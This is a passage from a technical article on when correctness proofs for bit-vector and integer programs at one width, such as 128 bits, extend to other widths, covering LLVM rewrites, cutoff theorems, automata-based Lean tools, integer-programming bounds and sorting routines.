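| Sum | c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + c₃ | c₀ + c₁ + c₂ | c₀ + c₁ | c₀ |

The top byte of the product is the total, and the shift by w − 8 moves it to the bottom. If the four bytes of x contain 3, 5, 0 and 8 ones, from left to right, the bytes of the product are 16, 13, 8 and 8, and the program returns 16.

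The same argument works at any width that is a multiple of 8, as long as every sum fits in its byte. A byte holds at most 255, and the total at 248 bits is at most 248, so no sum overflows and the program is correct at all 31 multiples of 8 up to 248.

A 256-bit input x has 32 bytes. If every bit of x is 1, each byte has a count of 8, and the sums from right to left are 8, 16, 24 and so on. The 31st sum is 248, which fits in a byte. The 32nd is 256, so the top byte wraps to 0, the carry is lost, and the program returns 0 instead of 256. This is the only one of the 2^256 inputs for which the program fails, because every other input has at most 255 ones and none of its sums overflows.

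Code that stores the count of 1s in a single byte must fail at 256 bits, because the count can be anything from 0 to 256. That makes 257 possible answers, and a byte has only 256 values.

LLVM's code avoids this error because it does not use the method above 128 bits. It also requires the width to be a multiple of 8. At 12 bits, the repeated constant would be 0x101 (257) and the final shift would be by 4, so for x = 1 the program would compute 257 >> 4, which is 16.

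Another well-known bit count fails at a more common width, 64 bits. It comes from assembly code in *HAKMEM*, a collection of programming tricks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Microsoft's *Bit Fiddling* gives a 32-bit version in C. The C version counts the ones in each group of six bits, then adds the counts by taking the remainder after division by 63. This works because 64 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 63, so each group contributes its own count wherever it stands in the number. The remainder equals the total as long as the total is at most 62. If the same method is extended to 64 bits, it returns 0 for a number with 63 ones and 1 for a number with 64 ones. It fails for 65 inputs, the 64 that contain a single 0 and the one that contains none. A proof at 32 bits would be valid even though the method fails at the next standard width.

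### Claims that depend on a number pattern

Some claims hold at all the usual widths, which are even, and fail at odd widths between them. For example, the largest w-bit number, 2^w − 1, is divisible by 3 exactly when w is even. Adding two bits to the width multiplies 2^w by 4, and multiplying a number by 4 doesn't change its remainder when divided by 3. So 2^w leaves a remainder of 1 at every even width and 2 at every odd width. The largest number is 15 at 4 bits and 255 at 8 bits, both multiples of 3, but it is 7 at 3 bits and 31 at 5 bits.

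A program can depend on this pattern without visibly referring to it. Suppose a program has to compute y / 3 without a slow division, where y is a multiple of 3. Let M be 2^w − 1, and let c be 2 · (M / 3) + 1, with M / 3 rounded down. The compiler can work out c in advance, and the program returns y · c.

At an even width, M is divisible by 3, so 3c = 2M + 3 = 2^(w+1) + 1, which wraps around to 1. If y = 3q, the program correctly returns y · c = q. At an odd width, dividing M by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, which the rounding drops. Then 3c = 2(M − 1) + 3 = 2^(w+1) − 1, which wraps around to −1, so the program returns −q.

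At 4 bits, for example, c is 11. For y = 6 the product is 66, which wraps to 2. At 5 bits c is 21, and the product is 126, which wraps to 30, the 5-bit form of −2. The program is correct at 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 bits, but at 33 bits it returns 8,589,934,590 for 6 / 3.

Few programming languages offer 33-bit integers, but Mukherjee and Regehr point out that LLVM allows integers of any width and encourages their use. Its developers therefore have to watch for patterns that hold only at some widths. For example, to rotate a w-bit number by c places, LLVM needs the remainder of c divided by w. When w is a power of two, c AND (w − 1) gives this remainder quickly. At 24 bits, 8 AND 23 gives 0 instead of 8, so rotating the number 1 by eight places would leave it unchanged. LLVM therefore uses the shortcut only when the width is a power of two.

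### Several widths in one program

A program that converts values between widths has more than one width, and a proof covers only the combination of widths in its formula. Suppose a program extends an unsigned w-bit number to m bits and squares it. The result is exact for every input if m is at least 2w. With 4-bit inputs and an 8-bit result, the largest square is 225, which fits. With 5-bit inputs and the same 8-bit result, the largest square is 961, which wraps to 193. A programmer who widens the inputs from 64 to 128 bits therefore also has to widen the result from 128 to 256 bits.

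The number of width combinations grows quickly. A program that cuts x down to fewer bits and then extends the result with zeros has three widths, and the middle one must be smaller than the other two. If no width exceeds 64 bits, there are 85,344 valid combinations.

The kind of extension matters too. Unsigned numbers need zeros in the new upper bits, while signed numbers need copies of the top bit. Cranelift got this wrong on 64-bit Arm processors, where it used a 64-bit instruction for narrower divisions. In the example in GitLab's *CVE-2022-31169* (2022), Cranelift extended the unsigned 32-bit divisor 0xfffffffe to 0xfffffffffffffffe. Dividing 0xffffffff by the original divisor gives 1, but dividing it by the extended one gives 0. A 64-bit division needs no extension, so a proof or test at 64 bits would not have revealed the error.

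### Transfer upwards and downwards

Correctness at one width does not guarantee correctness at wider or narrower ones. The shift by 127, for example, fails at both. Even a long run of successful proofs does not guarantee correctness at the next width, since the bit count is correct at 31 consecutive multiples of 8 and wrong at the next.

A claim can also hold at every width except the smallest. Read as a signed number, the constant 1 is greater than 0 at every width from two bits up, but a one-bit signed number can only be 0 or −1, and the bit pattern 1 stands for −1. Mukherjee and Regehr therefore stop Hydra from shrinking any variable to one bit when it simplifies a problem.

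Compiler developers nevertheless rely on proofs at narrow widths carrying over to wider ones. LLVM's *InstCombine contributor guide*, which gives the rules for adding rewrites to one of the compiler's main components, recommends 8-bit tests over 128-bit ones where possible because Alive2 can check them faster. It also advises contributors to reduce the width when a proof times out.

Under the guide, proofs should use variables in place of specific constants where possible, which guards against many errors like the shift by 127. For rewrites that depend on the width in a non-trivial way, contributors should test an unusual width such as 13 and confirm that the rewrite is correct at one bit. A 13-bit test would expose the faulty division by 3, because 13 is odd, but not a total that first overflows at 256 bits. An 8-bit proof of LLVM's own bit count would not include the multiplication, because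 the compiler leaves out that step when there is only one byte.

Checking many widths has a similar limit. Hydra accepts a rewrite as independent of width if Alive2 can prove it at every possible width up to a maximum, which Mukherjee and Regehr set to 64 bits. A faster mode checks only widths that are powers of two and restricts the rewrite to those widths. The bit count is correct at 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 bits, so checks at these widths would not reveal that it fails at 256.

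### What random tests can find

Testing a program at the new width is an obvious precaution, and it would quickly expose most of the errors above.

| Program | Correct at | Wrong at | Inputs with a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint program A, 64-bit inputs | 128-bit sum | 64-bit sum | just under half of all pairs |
| Top bit as x >> 127 | 128 bits | 256 bits | nearly all |
| Bit count | multiples of 8 up to 248 bits | 256 bits | one |
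| Division of multiples of 3 | even widths | 33 bits | every multiple of 3 except 0 |
| Square with an 8-bit result | 4-bit inputs | 5-bit inputs | half |

The Arm division bug was also easy to trigger. If the bug affected every unsigned 32-bit divisor with a top bit of 1 in the same way, about one in eight random dividend-divisor pairs would give the wrong quotient. Wasmtime's developers found the bug by differential fuzzing, which runs automatically generated programs on several implementations and compares the results.

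For the bit count at 256 bits, a random test has a one in 2^256 (about 10^77) chance of hitting the failing input. Running a billion tests a second for 14 billion years would have less than a one in 10^50 chance of finding it. More than 99.99% of random 256-bit numbers contain between 96 and 160 ones, and the error occurs only when all 256 bits are ones. The error is much easier to find at 512 bits, where slightly more than half of all inputs have at least 256 ones and so give a wrong result.

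A programmer who tests the largest value would find the 256-bit error. The documentation for *cnfy-uint 0.2.3*, a 256-bit integer library on Docs.rs, includes this test, with an expected count of 256. The library counts the 1s in each 64-bit part separately and adds the counts as 32-bit numbers, which can easily hold the total.

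## When checking a few widths is provably enough

As the bit count shows, a run of successful checks does not by itself prove that a program is correct at the next width. For some kinds of program, though, a mathematical argument can prove that a program is correct at all widths if it is correct at every width up to some cutoff. A solver then only has to check the widths up to the cutoff, and the result does not depend on the small-scope hypothesis.

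The cutoff depends on how information moves between bit positions. Bitwise operations handle each position separately, addition passes a carry from each position to the next, and multiplication combines bits from many positions.

### Bitwise expressions

AND, OR, XOR and NOT treat every bit position separately and in the same way. An equation between expressions that use only these operations therefore has a cutoff of one bit.

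Suppose the two expressions give different results for some 128-bit inputs. The results differ in at least one bit, say bit 57. Bit 57 of each result depends only on bit 57 of each input, so the expressions also differ at width 1 when given those input bits. Conversely, if the expressions differ for some one-bit inputs, repeating each input bit 128 times gives 128-bit inputs for which they differ. The two expressions are therefore equal at every width if and only if they are equal at width 1.

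For example, checking four one-bit cases is enough to prove that (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y) equals x XOR y at every width. The expressions may also contain the constants whose bits are all 0 or all 1, but not the number 1, because its lowest bit differs from the rest. The argument doesn't cover multiplication either. For instance, x · y and x AND y agree on all one-bit inputs but differ on some two-bit inputs.

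### Bitwise programs with comparisons

Programs that branch usually compare values. Johannsen (2002), in *Speeding Up Hardware Verification by Automated Data Path Scaling*, extended the one-bit result to formulas that also require certain values to differ. The theorem gives a width at which the narrowed design always passes or fails verification exactly when the original does. Chip companies were already narrowing their designs by hand to speed up verification, but they often relied on a designer's intuition, without this guarantee.

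Suppose a formula consists of any bitwise equations between k variables of equal width, plus a list of pairs of variables that must differ from each other. Let p be the number of separate pieces in a graph with a point for each variable and a line joining each listed pair. If the formula has a solution at any width, it has one at k − p bits, or at one bit if k − p is zero.

A short proof starts by writing the solution as a table with one row for each variable and one column for each bit position. The equations are bitwise, so each column satisfies them on its own, and any selection of columns is a narrower solution of the equations. The selection also has to preserve the required differences, so we go through the columns from highest to lowest and keep a column only if it separates a listed pair that no earlier column has separated. The variables in each piece of the graph start as one group,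 so there are p groups at first. Each kept column splits at least one group. Since k variables can form at most k groups, we keep at most k − p columns.

The same selection works when the formula requires x < y instead of x ≠ y, because the highest position where two numbers differ determines which is larger, and the procedure always keeps that position for a listed pair. A solution can also be widened without changing any comparison by repeating the top bit of every variable.

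In a correctness check, a solution is a counterexample. Suppose a program returns b if a < b and otherwise returns a, and the specification requires the result r to equal one of the inputs and be at least as large as both. The comparisons connect all three variables, so k − p is 3 − 1 = 2. Checking all sixteen pairs of 2-bit inputs is therefore enough to prove that the program computes the maximum at every width.

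Each comparison adds at most one line to the graph, and so at most one bit to the cutoff. If the specification is a bitwise formula for the result, the final check adds one more bit. A bitwise program with ten comparisons then has a cutoff of at most 11 bits, and a 128-bit proof covers every width if the program has at most 127 comparisons.

Johannsen proved that some formulas need all k − p bits, so the bound cannot be lowered in general. For example, suppose a formula requires that x ≠ y, that y ≠ z, and that the bits of x, y and z in each position are either 0, 1, 1 or 1, 1, 0. One bit is not enough, because the first pattern makes y equal to z and the second makes x equal to y. With two bits, x = 01, y = 11 and z = 10 is a solution. The bound is easy to compute, but finding the smallest sufficient width for a particular formula is NP-complete.

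Writing widths compactly makes satisfiability NEXPTIME-complete for general bit-vector formulas. *Is Satisfiability of Quantified Bit-Vector Formulas Stable Under Bit-Width Changes?* (Jonáš and Strejček, 2018) reports that Kovásznai and colleagues used Johannsen's theorem to show that bitwise formulas have the same complexity whether or not widths are written compactly. The complexity stays the same because a solver can shrink a width of 128 million before it translates anything into single bits.

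### Sums of bitwise terms

Addition breaks the separation between positions, but a truth table can still settle many equations that contain it. The equation behind midpoint program B is an example:

a + b = (a XOR b) + 2(a AND b)

The table below treats a and b as single bits and adds them as ordinary integers, without wraparound.

| a | b | a + b | a XOR b | 2(a AND b) | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
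| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The two sides agree in all four rows, and this proves the equation at every width. A number is the sum of its bits, each multiplied by its place value (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), so position i contributes to each side 2^i times that side's value in one row of the table. These contributions match in every position, so the totals match. For 200 and 100, the right-hand side is 172 + 2 · 64, which is 300.

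Program B is correct at every width. The exact sum of a and b is (a XOR b) + 2(a AND b). Because 2(a AND b) is even, halving the sum and rounding down gives ((a XOR b) >> 1) + (a AND b), which is what program B computes. Its final addition cannot overflow, since the midpoint of two w-bit numbers is never larger than the larger of them. The proof needs the equation for the sum to hold for exact integers, because halving a sum that has already wrapped around gives program A's error.

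The method works for any equation between sums of bitwise terms with fixed integer coefficients. Bhat's 2025 talk *How to Trust your Peephole Rewrites* presents it as a Lean tool called bv_mba, named after "mixed Boolean-arithmetic". Such mixtures are common in obfuscated code, where long expressions replace simple equivalents to hide what a program does. The table has 2^n rows for n variables, however long the expressions are.

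An equation can hold at one width but not at others. Moving all its terms to one side leaves a sum that must equal zero, and we call the value of this sum in each row of the table the row sum. The equation holds at width w exactly when 2^w divides every row sum. If 2^w divides every row sum, the whole expression is a multiple of 2^w and wraps to zero. Conversely, repeating any row's bits in all w positions gives the row sum times 2^w − 1, which wraps to minus the row sum. If the equation holds at width w, this must be zero, so 2^w divides the row sum.

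A 128-bit proof of such an equation therefore covers every width if every row sum is smaller than 2^128 in absolute value, because the only multiple of 2^128 in that range is zero. Ordinary coefficients easily meet this condition, but large ones may not. The equation 2^64 · x = 0 has a row sum of 2^64, so it is true at every width up to 64 and false at 65, where x = 1 is a counterexample.

Smaller constants can cause the same problem at smaller widths. The equation x + 255x = 0 holds at 8 bits, where 255 is another way to write −1, but fails at 9 bits. If the programmer had written −1 instead of 255, it would hold at every width.

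The table must use ordinary integers for the same reason. With wraparound at one bit, 1 + 1 is 0, so the false equation a + b = a XOR b passes in all four rows. With ordinary integers, the last row fails because 1 + 1 is 2 and 1 XOR 1 is 0. The same mismatch appears at every width above one bit, so the equation holds only at one bit.

### Carries as the state of an automaton

A truth table cannot handle programs that apply a bitwise operation to the result of an addition or subtraction, as in x AND (x − 1), which clears the lowest 1 in x. It also cannot handle claims that apply only under some condition. A finite automaton can handle both. It is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time and updates its state after each.

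Here each symbol is a column containing one bit from every input, and the automaton reads the columns from the lowest position upwards. Its state consists of the carry from each addition, which is the only information it needs from earlier columns. An equation is correct at every width if its two sides produce the same bit for every possible column in every reachable state.

The equation (a AND b) + (a OR b) = a + b has one addition on each side, so there are two carries and four possible states. Both carries start at 0. In any column, the bits of a AND b and a OR b have the same total as the bits of a and b: 0 if both input bits are 0, 1 if exactly one is 1, and 2 if both are 1. So if the carries are equal, the two sides produce the same sum bit and the same new carry.

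| Carry on both sides | Bits of a and b | Sum bit on both sides | Next carry on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | one of each | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | one of each | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two states with unequal carries are unreachable, and the sum bits agree in the other two, so the equation is correct for any number of columns.

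The number of states also gives a cutoff. The shortest input that reveals an error never puts the automaton in the same state twice, because removing the columns between the two visits would give a shorter one. An automaton with S states therefore shows any error within S columns. An equation on variables with seven additions and subtractions in total has at most 2^7 = 128 combinations of carries, however many bitwise operations it contains. Its lower bits never depend on higher ones, so an error at a narrower width is also an error at 128 bits, and a 128-bit proof therefore covers every width.

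Literal constants add states, roughly one for each bit of the constant. Five of the formulas that Jonáš and Strejček studied contain a 32-bit constant that ends in 22 zeros. At 22 bits or fewer, only the constant's zeros are left, and the formulas change from solvable to unsolvable or the reverse.

For claims with conditions or comparisons, the automaton must also record whether each equation has held and which of two numbers is smaller, based on the bits read so far. This takes only a little more memory, but checking a single width may no longer be enough. Consider the claim that if x XOR (x + x) has a 1 in every position, then the top bit of x is 0. The condition forces the bits of x to alternate, starting with a 1 on the right. At 8 bits, x is 01010101, so the claim is true, but at 7 bits, x is 1010101, so it is false. The claim is true at every even width, including 128, and false at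 every odd one. For this kind of claim, the solver has to check all widths up to the number of states in the automaton.

The cutoff can also be larger than 128. An artificial program with two inputs, y and z, shows how. It returns y AND z if both of these equations hold, and otherwise returns 0:

- y = 2 · NOT y
- z = 2 · (z XOR y)

The equations make the columns count up in binary from right to left. At 4 bits, the only solution is y = 1010 and z = 1100, whose columns are 0, 1, 2 and 3 when z supplies the upper digit. The leftmost column contains two 1s, so the program returns 1000. At 3 bits or fewer, the count does not reach 3, and the program always returns 0.

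Each additional input, with an equation of the same kind, doubles the length of the count. With eight inputs, the columns first reach 255 (eight 1s in binary) in position 256. The claim that this program always returns 0 is therefore true at every width up to 255 bits, but at 256 bits it is false for exactly one combination of inputs. The program has a cutoff, and an automaton could find the error, but a valid 128-bit proof would not reveal it.

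### Automatic proofs in Lean

Bhat also describes a Lean tool called bv_automata that applies the automaton method to claims about every width. The tool builds a small automaton for each operation in the claim and combines them into one. The combined automaton outputs 1 as long as the claim holds, so the tool has to prove that this automaton never outputs anything else.

One technique for this is k-induction. The tool shows that the claim holds for the first k columns, and that k correct columns in a row are always followed by another. One example, from the slides *Mechanized Finite Domain Solvers*, is the claim that a + b equals a OR b whenever a AND b is 0. No column contains two 1s, so if the carry into a column is 0, the carry out of it is also 0. The sum bit then equals the OR of the input bits. Since the first carry is 0, the claim holds in every column.

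The tool can express bitwise operations, equality, addition, negation and multiplication by a constant, and it can combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". It treats a left shift of a by two places as a + a + a + a. Right shifts are less direct, because they move bits from higher positions to lower ones. For a right shift by one place, the tool introduces a new variable b and requires each bit of b to equal the next higher bit of a.

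Bhat and three co-authors published the finished procedures in 2025, with Lean proofs that the algorithms are correct. The procedures solved every problem drawn from *Hacker's Delight*, a book of bit-manipulation tricks, and every problem in a collection of obfuscated expressions, but only 27% of the rewrites taken from LLVM's tests. The first two collections consist mostly of formulas in bitwise operations and addition, which suit these methods, while real compiler rewrites are more varied.

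The difficult rewrites in Bhat's talk include about 2,000 that involve several widths, about 500 with constants that suit only one width, and about 500 that use operations such as multiplication and division. A constant may only need restating in terms of the width w. For example, 7 at 3 bits may stand for 2^w − 1.

Before these tools existed, Lean and similar proof assistants offered little automation for proofs that cover every width. *Verifying Peephole Rewriting In SSA Compiler IRs* (2024), which describes a Lean framework for such proofs, points out that even recent work on generalizing rewrites could only test a concrete set of widths. Hydra's check of every width up to 64 is one such test. The automaton bound shows when such a check is already a proof. 64 bits are enough for an equation on variables that uses at most six additions and subtractions and otherwise only bitwise operations.

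### Multiplication of variables

The automaton cannot handle multiplication of two variables because each new bit position adds more partial products. The carry can grow without limit as the numbers get wider, so no fixed number of states can store it.

Correctness may depend on number theory. Jonáš and Strejček found four formulas in a standard benchmark collection that have solutions at odd widths but none at even widths. The formulas contain the product x · x, which at an odd width w can equal 2^(w−1), the number with a 1 only in its top bit. At 5 bits, for example, 4 · 4 is 16, or 10000 in binary. This is impossible at even widths, because 2^(w−1) then has an odd number of factors of 2, while a nonzero square has an even number. Wrapping around does not change that number unless the result is zero.

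The first failure can also come well beyond 128 bits for reasons that have nothing to do with wraparound. Suppose a program takes x and y and returns 1 if y is positive and x · x = 277 · y · y + 1. It returns 0 in all other cases, including whenever a calculation overflows. The claim is that the program always returns 0. The smallest solution of the equation is:

- x = 159,150,073,798,980,475,849
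- y = 9,562,401,173,878,027,020

The square of this x needs 135 bits. The claim is therefore true at every width from 9 bits, the smallest that can hold the constant 277, to 134 bits, and false at 135. A 128-bit proof of the claim would be valid, but it would not show that the claim holds at every larger width.

The same construction shows that no general method can find a cutoff for programs with multiplication. For any polynomial equation with integer coefficients, a loop-free program can compute both sides and return 1 only if they are equal and nothing overflowed. To detect an overflow in x · y, it can divide the product by x and check that the result is y. If the equation has a solution in natural numbers, the program returns 1 at some large enough width. If it has none, the program always returns 0 at every width that can hold its constants.

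An algorithm that computed a cutoff for every such program would therefore settle every such equation, since checking the widths up to the cutoff takes finite work. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can settle all of these equations. Particular programs with multiplication can still have a cutoff, or a proof that covers every width. *Towards Bit-Width-Independent Proofs in SMT Solvers* (Niemetz, Preiner and colleagues, 2019) translates claims about every width into a form of integer arithmetic that is itself undecidable, and still proves many of them.

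### Variable shifts and several widths

A shift by a fixed distance needs a fixed amount of memory, but a shift by a variable distance may move a bit from any position to any other. Even three such shifts can make the first failure surprisingly late:

- s = 1 << 3
- t = 1 << s
- r = 1 << t

Here << is a left shift, and shifting a w-bit value by w or more places gives 0, as in SMT-LIB. At 128 bits, s is 8 and t is 256, so r is 0. In fact, r is 0 at every width from 9 to 256 bits, but at 257 bits it is 2^256. A fourth shift, 1 << r, gives 0 at every width from 257 to 2^256 bits and a nonzero value at 2^256 + 1 bits. Any cutoff that covers programs like these must grow much faster than the number of carry states, so checking every width below it quickly becomes impossible.

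There are also specifications that a finite automaton cannot express, even if the program looks simple. The number of 1s in an input can be as large as its width, but an automaton with a fixed number of states can count only up to a fixed limit. It therefore cannot express the specification of the bit-counting code that fails at 256 bits.

With several widths, a cutoff has to cover every valid combination of them. An automaton can track where each number ends, which is enough to describe zero-extending a w-bit number to m bits. But it cannot test whether m is at least 2w, the condition under which the squaring program is exact. To do so, it would have to count w columns and then check that at least w more follow, and w can exceed any fixed number of states.

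Whether an algorithm can decide a claim about several widths depends on which operations the claim contains. Niemetz and colleagues credit Pichora with an earlier formal language for bit-vectors of variable width and a procedure for deciding claims in it. Bhat listed support for several widths, including extension with zeros or copies of the sign bit, as work in progress. *Mechanized Finite Domain Solvers* presents as an open question whether claims for every width remain decidable once programs can join two bit-vectors end to end.

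## From 128-bit values to integers of any size

The cutoffs so far apply to arithmetic that wraps around. Python's integers never wrap, so a proof about a Python program must cover exact sums and products. A 128-bit proof covers them only if the tool translates the program correctly.

The simplest translation replaces each Python operation with the 128-bit operation of the same name. Under this wraparound encoding, a solver rejects the midpoint program A, (a + b) >> 1, although it is correct in Python. The solver also accepts the overflow test that checks whether a + b is smaller than a, although this test never detects anything in Python.

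An exact encoding limits the inputs to 128 bits but gives every later result enough bits to avoid overflow. A sum may need one more bit than the longer of its two terms, a product may need as many bits as both factors together, and negative results need a sign bit. A loop-free program has a fixed list of operations, so a tool can work out these widths in advance, though they can become very large. Repeatedly squaring a 128-bit input, ten times in all, can produce a number up to 131,072 bits long.

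A proof with the exact encoding shows that the Python program is correct for all inputs from 0 to 2^128 − 1. A wraparound proof shows this only for inputs small enough that nothing overflows. In both cases, the program could still fail on larger inputs. A theorem rules this out for some kinds of program.

### Linear programs

A linear program here is one that only adds, subtracts, multiplies by constants and compares. For example, a program might take two non-negative integers x and y and return x − y if x ≥ 2y, and y otherwise. The specification requires it to return the larger of x − y and y.

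Each run follows one path through the program and matches one case of the specification. An error on a given pair of paths is a whole-number solution to a list of linear inequalities. If the program returns x − y where the specification requires y, and x − y is too large, the list is:

- x − 2y ≥ 0, so that the program returns x − y
- 2y − x ≥ 1, so that the specification requires y
- x − 2y ≥ 1, so that x − y is larger than y

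The first two inequalities contradict each other, so this error cannot occur. The other combinations give similar lists. Division by a constant can also be written as linear inequalities. In Python, (a + b) // 2 is the integer q for which 2q ≤ a + b ≤ 2q + 1, so program A is linear too.

Solving such lists in whole numbers is called integer programming. *On the Complexity of Integer Programming* (Papadimitriou, 1980) gave a simple proof that the problem is in NP. The 1981 journal version contains an explicit limit on the size of the smallest solution. If m linear equations in n unknowns, with all coefficients and constants between −a and a, have a solution in non-negative integers, they have one in which no unknown exceeds n(ma)^(2m+1).

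We can turn an inequality into an equation by adding an unknown for the amount by which one side exceeds the other. The list above then has three equations and five unknowns, and its largest number is 2. The bound is 5 · 6^7 = 1,399,680, which has 21 bits. The other lists have the same size, so an exact check of all inputs of up to 21 bits proves the program correct for all non-negative integers. If inputs can be negative, we can write each one as the difference of two non-negative unknowns, which increases n.

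The proof of the bound starts from a solution in which the sum of the unknowns is as small as possible. Let M be (ma)^m, and call an unknown large if it exceeds M. Each unknown has a column of m coefficients, one from each equation. Suppose we could multiply the columns of the large unknowns by whole numbers from 0 to M, not all zero, so that the results add up to zero. Subtracting each multiplier from its unknown would give a solution with a smaller sum, which is impossible.

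Since the columns cannot cancel in this way, we can use Farkas's lemma to combine the m equations into a single one in which every large unknown has a positive coefficient. The multipliers are whole numbers between −M and M. M is big enough for both steps because no determinant formed from the coefficients exceeds it. In the combined equation, the constant is at most maM, and each unknown that is not large contributes at most maM · M. The large unknowns therefore cannot exceed n · ma · M², which equals n(ma)^(2m+1).

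For three inequalities on three inputs, with numbers up to 100, m is 3 and n is 6. The bound is 6 · 300^7, about 1.3 × 10^18, which fits in 61 bits, so a 128-bit proof covers all non-negative integers. Even a wraparound proof is enough, because it includes all inputs of up to 61 bits, and sums of a few such inputs with coefficients up to 100 stay far below 2^128. If the program fails the wraparound check only because larger inputs overflow, as program A does, the user can restrict the inputs to 61 bits and rerun the check.

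If the numbers in the inequalities are near 2^31, the bound rises to 231 bits. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that a program proved correct for 128-bit values is correct for integers of any size, although it may be.

Some linear programs first fail beyond 128 bits, even with small constants. Suppose a program has 21 inputs and returns 1 if the first input is 1 and each later input is 100 times the one before it, and 0 otherwise. It can return 1 only if the last input is 100^20, or 10^40, which has 133 bits. On all 128-bit inputs, the program therefore agrees with one that always returns 0.

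### Tighter bounds for typical code

Papadimitriou's bound uses one number, a, for both coefficients and constants, and its exponent grows with every inequality. *Deciding Quantifier-Free Presburger Formulas Using Parameterized Solution Bounds* (Seshia and Bryant, 2005) gives a bound that is much smaller for typical programs. This bound treats difference constraints separately. A difference constraint compares two variables after adding a constant, as in x − y ≥ 5, or compares one variable with a constant.

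Let a formula have n variables and m constraints, of which k are not difference constraints. Let w be the largest number of variables in any constraint, a the largest coefficient and b the largest constant. If the formula has a solution, it has one with no value above

(n + 2) · s · (b + 1) · (aw)^k

where s is the smaller of n + 1 and m. The number of bits grows in proportion to k, but difference constraints hardly affect it. A chain of difference constraints can only add constants together, whereas other constraints can multiply a value repeatedly, as in the program with 21 inputs. The formula may combine its constraints with "and", "or" and "not", so a tool can apply the bound to a whole program without listing pairs of paths.

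The table compares the two bounds for three inequalities on three non-negative inputs, none of them a difference constraint.

| Numbers in the inequalities | Papadimitriou | Seshia and Bryant |
|---|---|---|
| All at most 100 | 61 bits | 36 bits |
| Coefficients at most 100, constants near 2^31 | 231 bits | 60 bits |
| All near 2^31 | 231 bits | 133 bits |

Large constants are therefore much less of a problem than large coefficients. With the tighter bound, a 128-bit proof is enough in the second case but still falls short in the third. (Seshia and Bryant quote Papadimitriou's bound in a weaker form, with an exponent of 2m + 3. It would give 84 bits in the first row.)

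If every constraint is a difference constraint, the bound shrinks to min(n, m) × (b + 1). A program that compares five inputs after adding constants of up to 1,000 needs values of at most 5,005, which fit in 13 bits.

Real programs often come close to this case. Seshia and Bryant examined formulas from four software verification projects, whose code included device drivers, OpenSSL and Java programs. In every formula, at least 97% of the constraints were difference constraints, and no other constraint had more than six variables. They tested 13 formulas with up to 7,224 constraints. After some refinements, their bound required between 12 and 46 bits per variable, so 128 bits would have been enough for all 13.

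In one formula, the part that needed the most bits had 263 constraints on 28 variables. For that part, Papadimitriou's bound would require more than 5,000 bits, while the refined bound required 21. Yet 8 bits were enough to settle this formula and nine similar ones. The proved bounds can be far above what a particular program needs, but without them nobody could tell from an 8-bit check that larger values were harmless.

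### Programs that only compare and move values

Code that sorts a fixed number of inputs often just compares and moves them, so only their order matters. Suppose such a program gives a wrong result for the inputs 10^50, 7 and 7. If we replace these with their ranks, 2, 1 and 1, every comparison has the same result, so the program makes the same moves and goes wrong in the same way. For k inputs, we therefore only need to check the values from 1 to k. This matches Seshia and Bryant's bound for difference constraints when all constants are zero.

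The check has to include ties. Three numbers can be in 13 orders: six without ties, six in which exactly two numbers are equal, and one in which all three are equal. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) timed sorting routines on these 13 patterns. Four numbers have 75 patterns and five have 541. A computer can run a short program on all of them almost instantly, and the result holds for integers of any size.

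*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, an early AI system from DeepMind that wrote this kind of program. AlphaDev built sorting routines one processor instruction at a time. It ran each partial program on test inputs and received a reward for correct outputs and for short or fast code. Its routine for sorting three numbers used 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version, and its routine for five used 42, compared with 46. For four numbers it matched the human version at 28. LLVM's C++ library adopted routines based on its results for all three sizes.

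One of the saved instructions came from a part of the standard routine that computes the minimum of three values, A, B and C. AlphaDev's version computes only the minimum of A and B, which is correct only because an earlier step ensures that B is not larger than C. Running the complete routine on every order of its inputs confirms that the shortcut is safe.

Mankowitz and colleagues also used AlphaDev to write a routine that decodes integers from Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and sending data. They tested it on 80 inputs that cover common cases. Decoding requires arithmetic on the input's bits, so the argument about order does not apply, and passing 80 tests does not prove the routine correct.

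Later work on sorting shows how easy it is to leave out a necessary case. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) found short sorting routines with a systematic search that was about a hundred times faster than AlphaDev's. They argued that a routine is correct for all inputs if it sorts every permutation of the numbers 1 to n. This is not true for the instructions they used, which can move a value if one number is less than another, or if it is greater. Neither instruction moves anything when the numbers are equal, and permutations of 1 to n never test that case.

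A counterexample is easy to build. The steps below are meant to put the smaller of a and b into a and the larger into b. They also take a third input, c, and use t for temporary storage.

1. Set t to c.
2. If a < b, set t to a.
3. If a > b, set t to b and then b to a.
4. Set a to t.

These steps work whenever a and b differ. If the inputs are 1, 1 and 2, neither condition holds, so t keeps the value 2 and the program copies it into a, which leaves 2, 1 and 2. If the rest of the program sorts these values correctly, it returns 1, 2, 2 instead of 1, 1, 2. The program would still pass all six tests on distinct numbers.

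The gap does not mean that the published routines are wrong. Ullrich and Hack's 11-instruction routine for three numbers also gives the right result for all seven patterns with ties. The gap also does not affect their proof that no 19-instruction routine of this kind can sort four numbers, because leaving out tests can only let more programs pass.

Leaving out more tests caused obvious failures. When Ullrich and Hack gave a solver only some of the permutations of four numbers, it produced a program in 23 minutes, but that program and every other one it found before the time limit were wrong.

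For programs built entirely from minimum and maximum operations, one bit per input is enough to check that they sort correctly. The guide to djbsort (2026), a sorting library, explains why using the example of a program that returns 27 before 18. If every input of 27 or more is replaced with 1 and every smaller input with 0, the program returns 1 before 0, because taking a minimum or maximum before the replacement gives the same result as taking it afterwards. Every sorting error therefore shows up on some input of 0s and 1s. This is the 0-1 principle, which *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) uses to extend results about 0s and 1s to integers.

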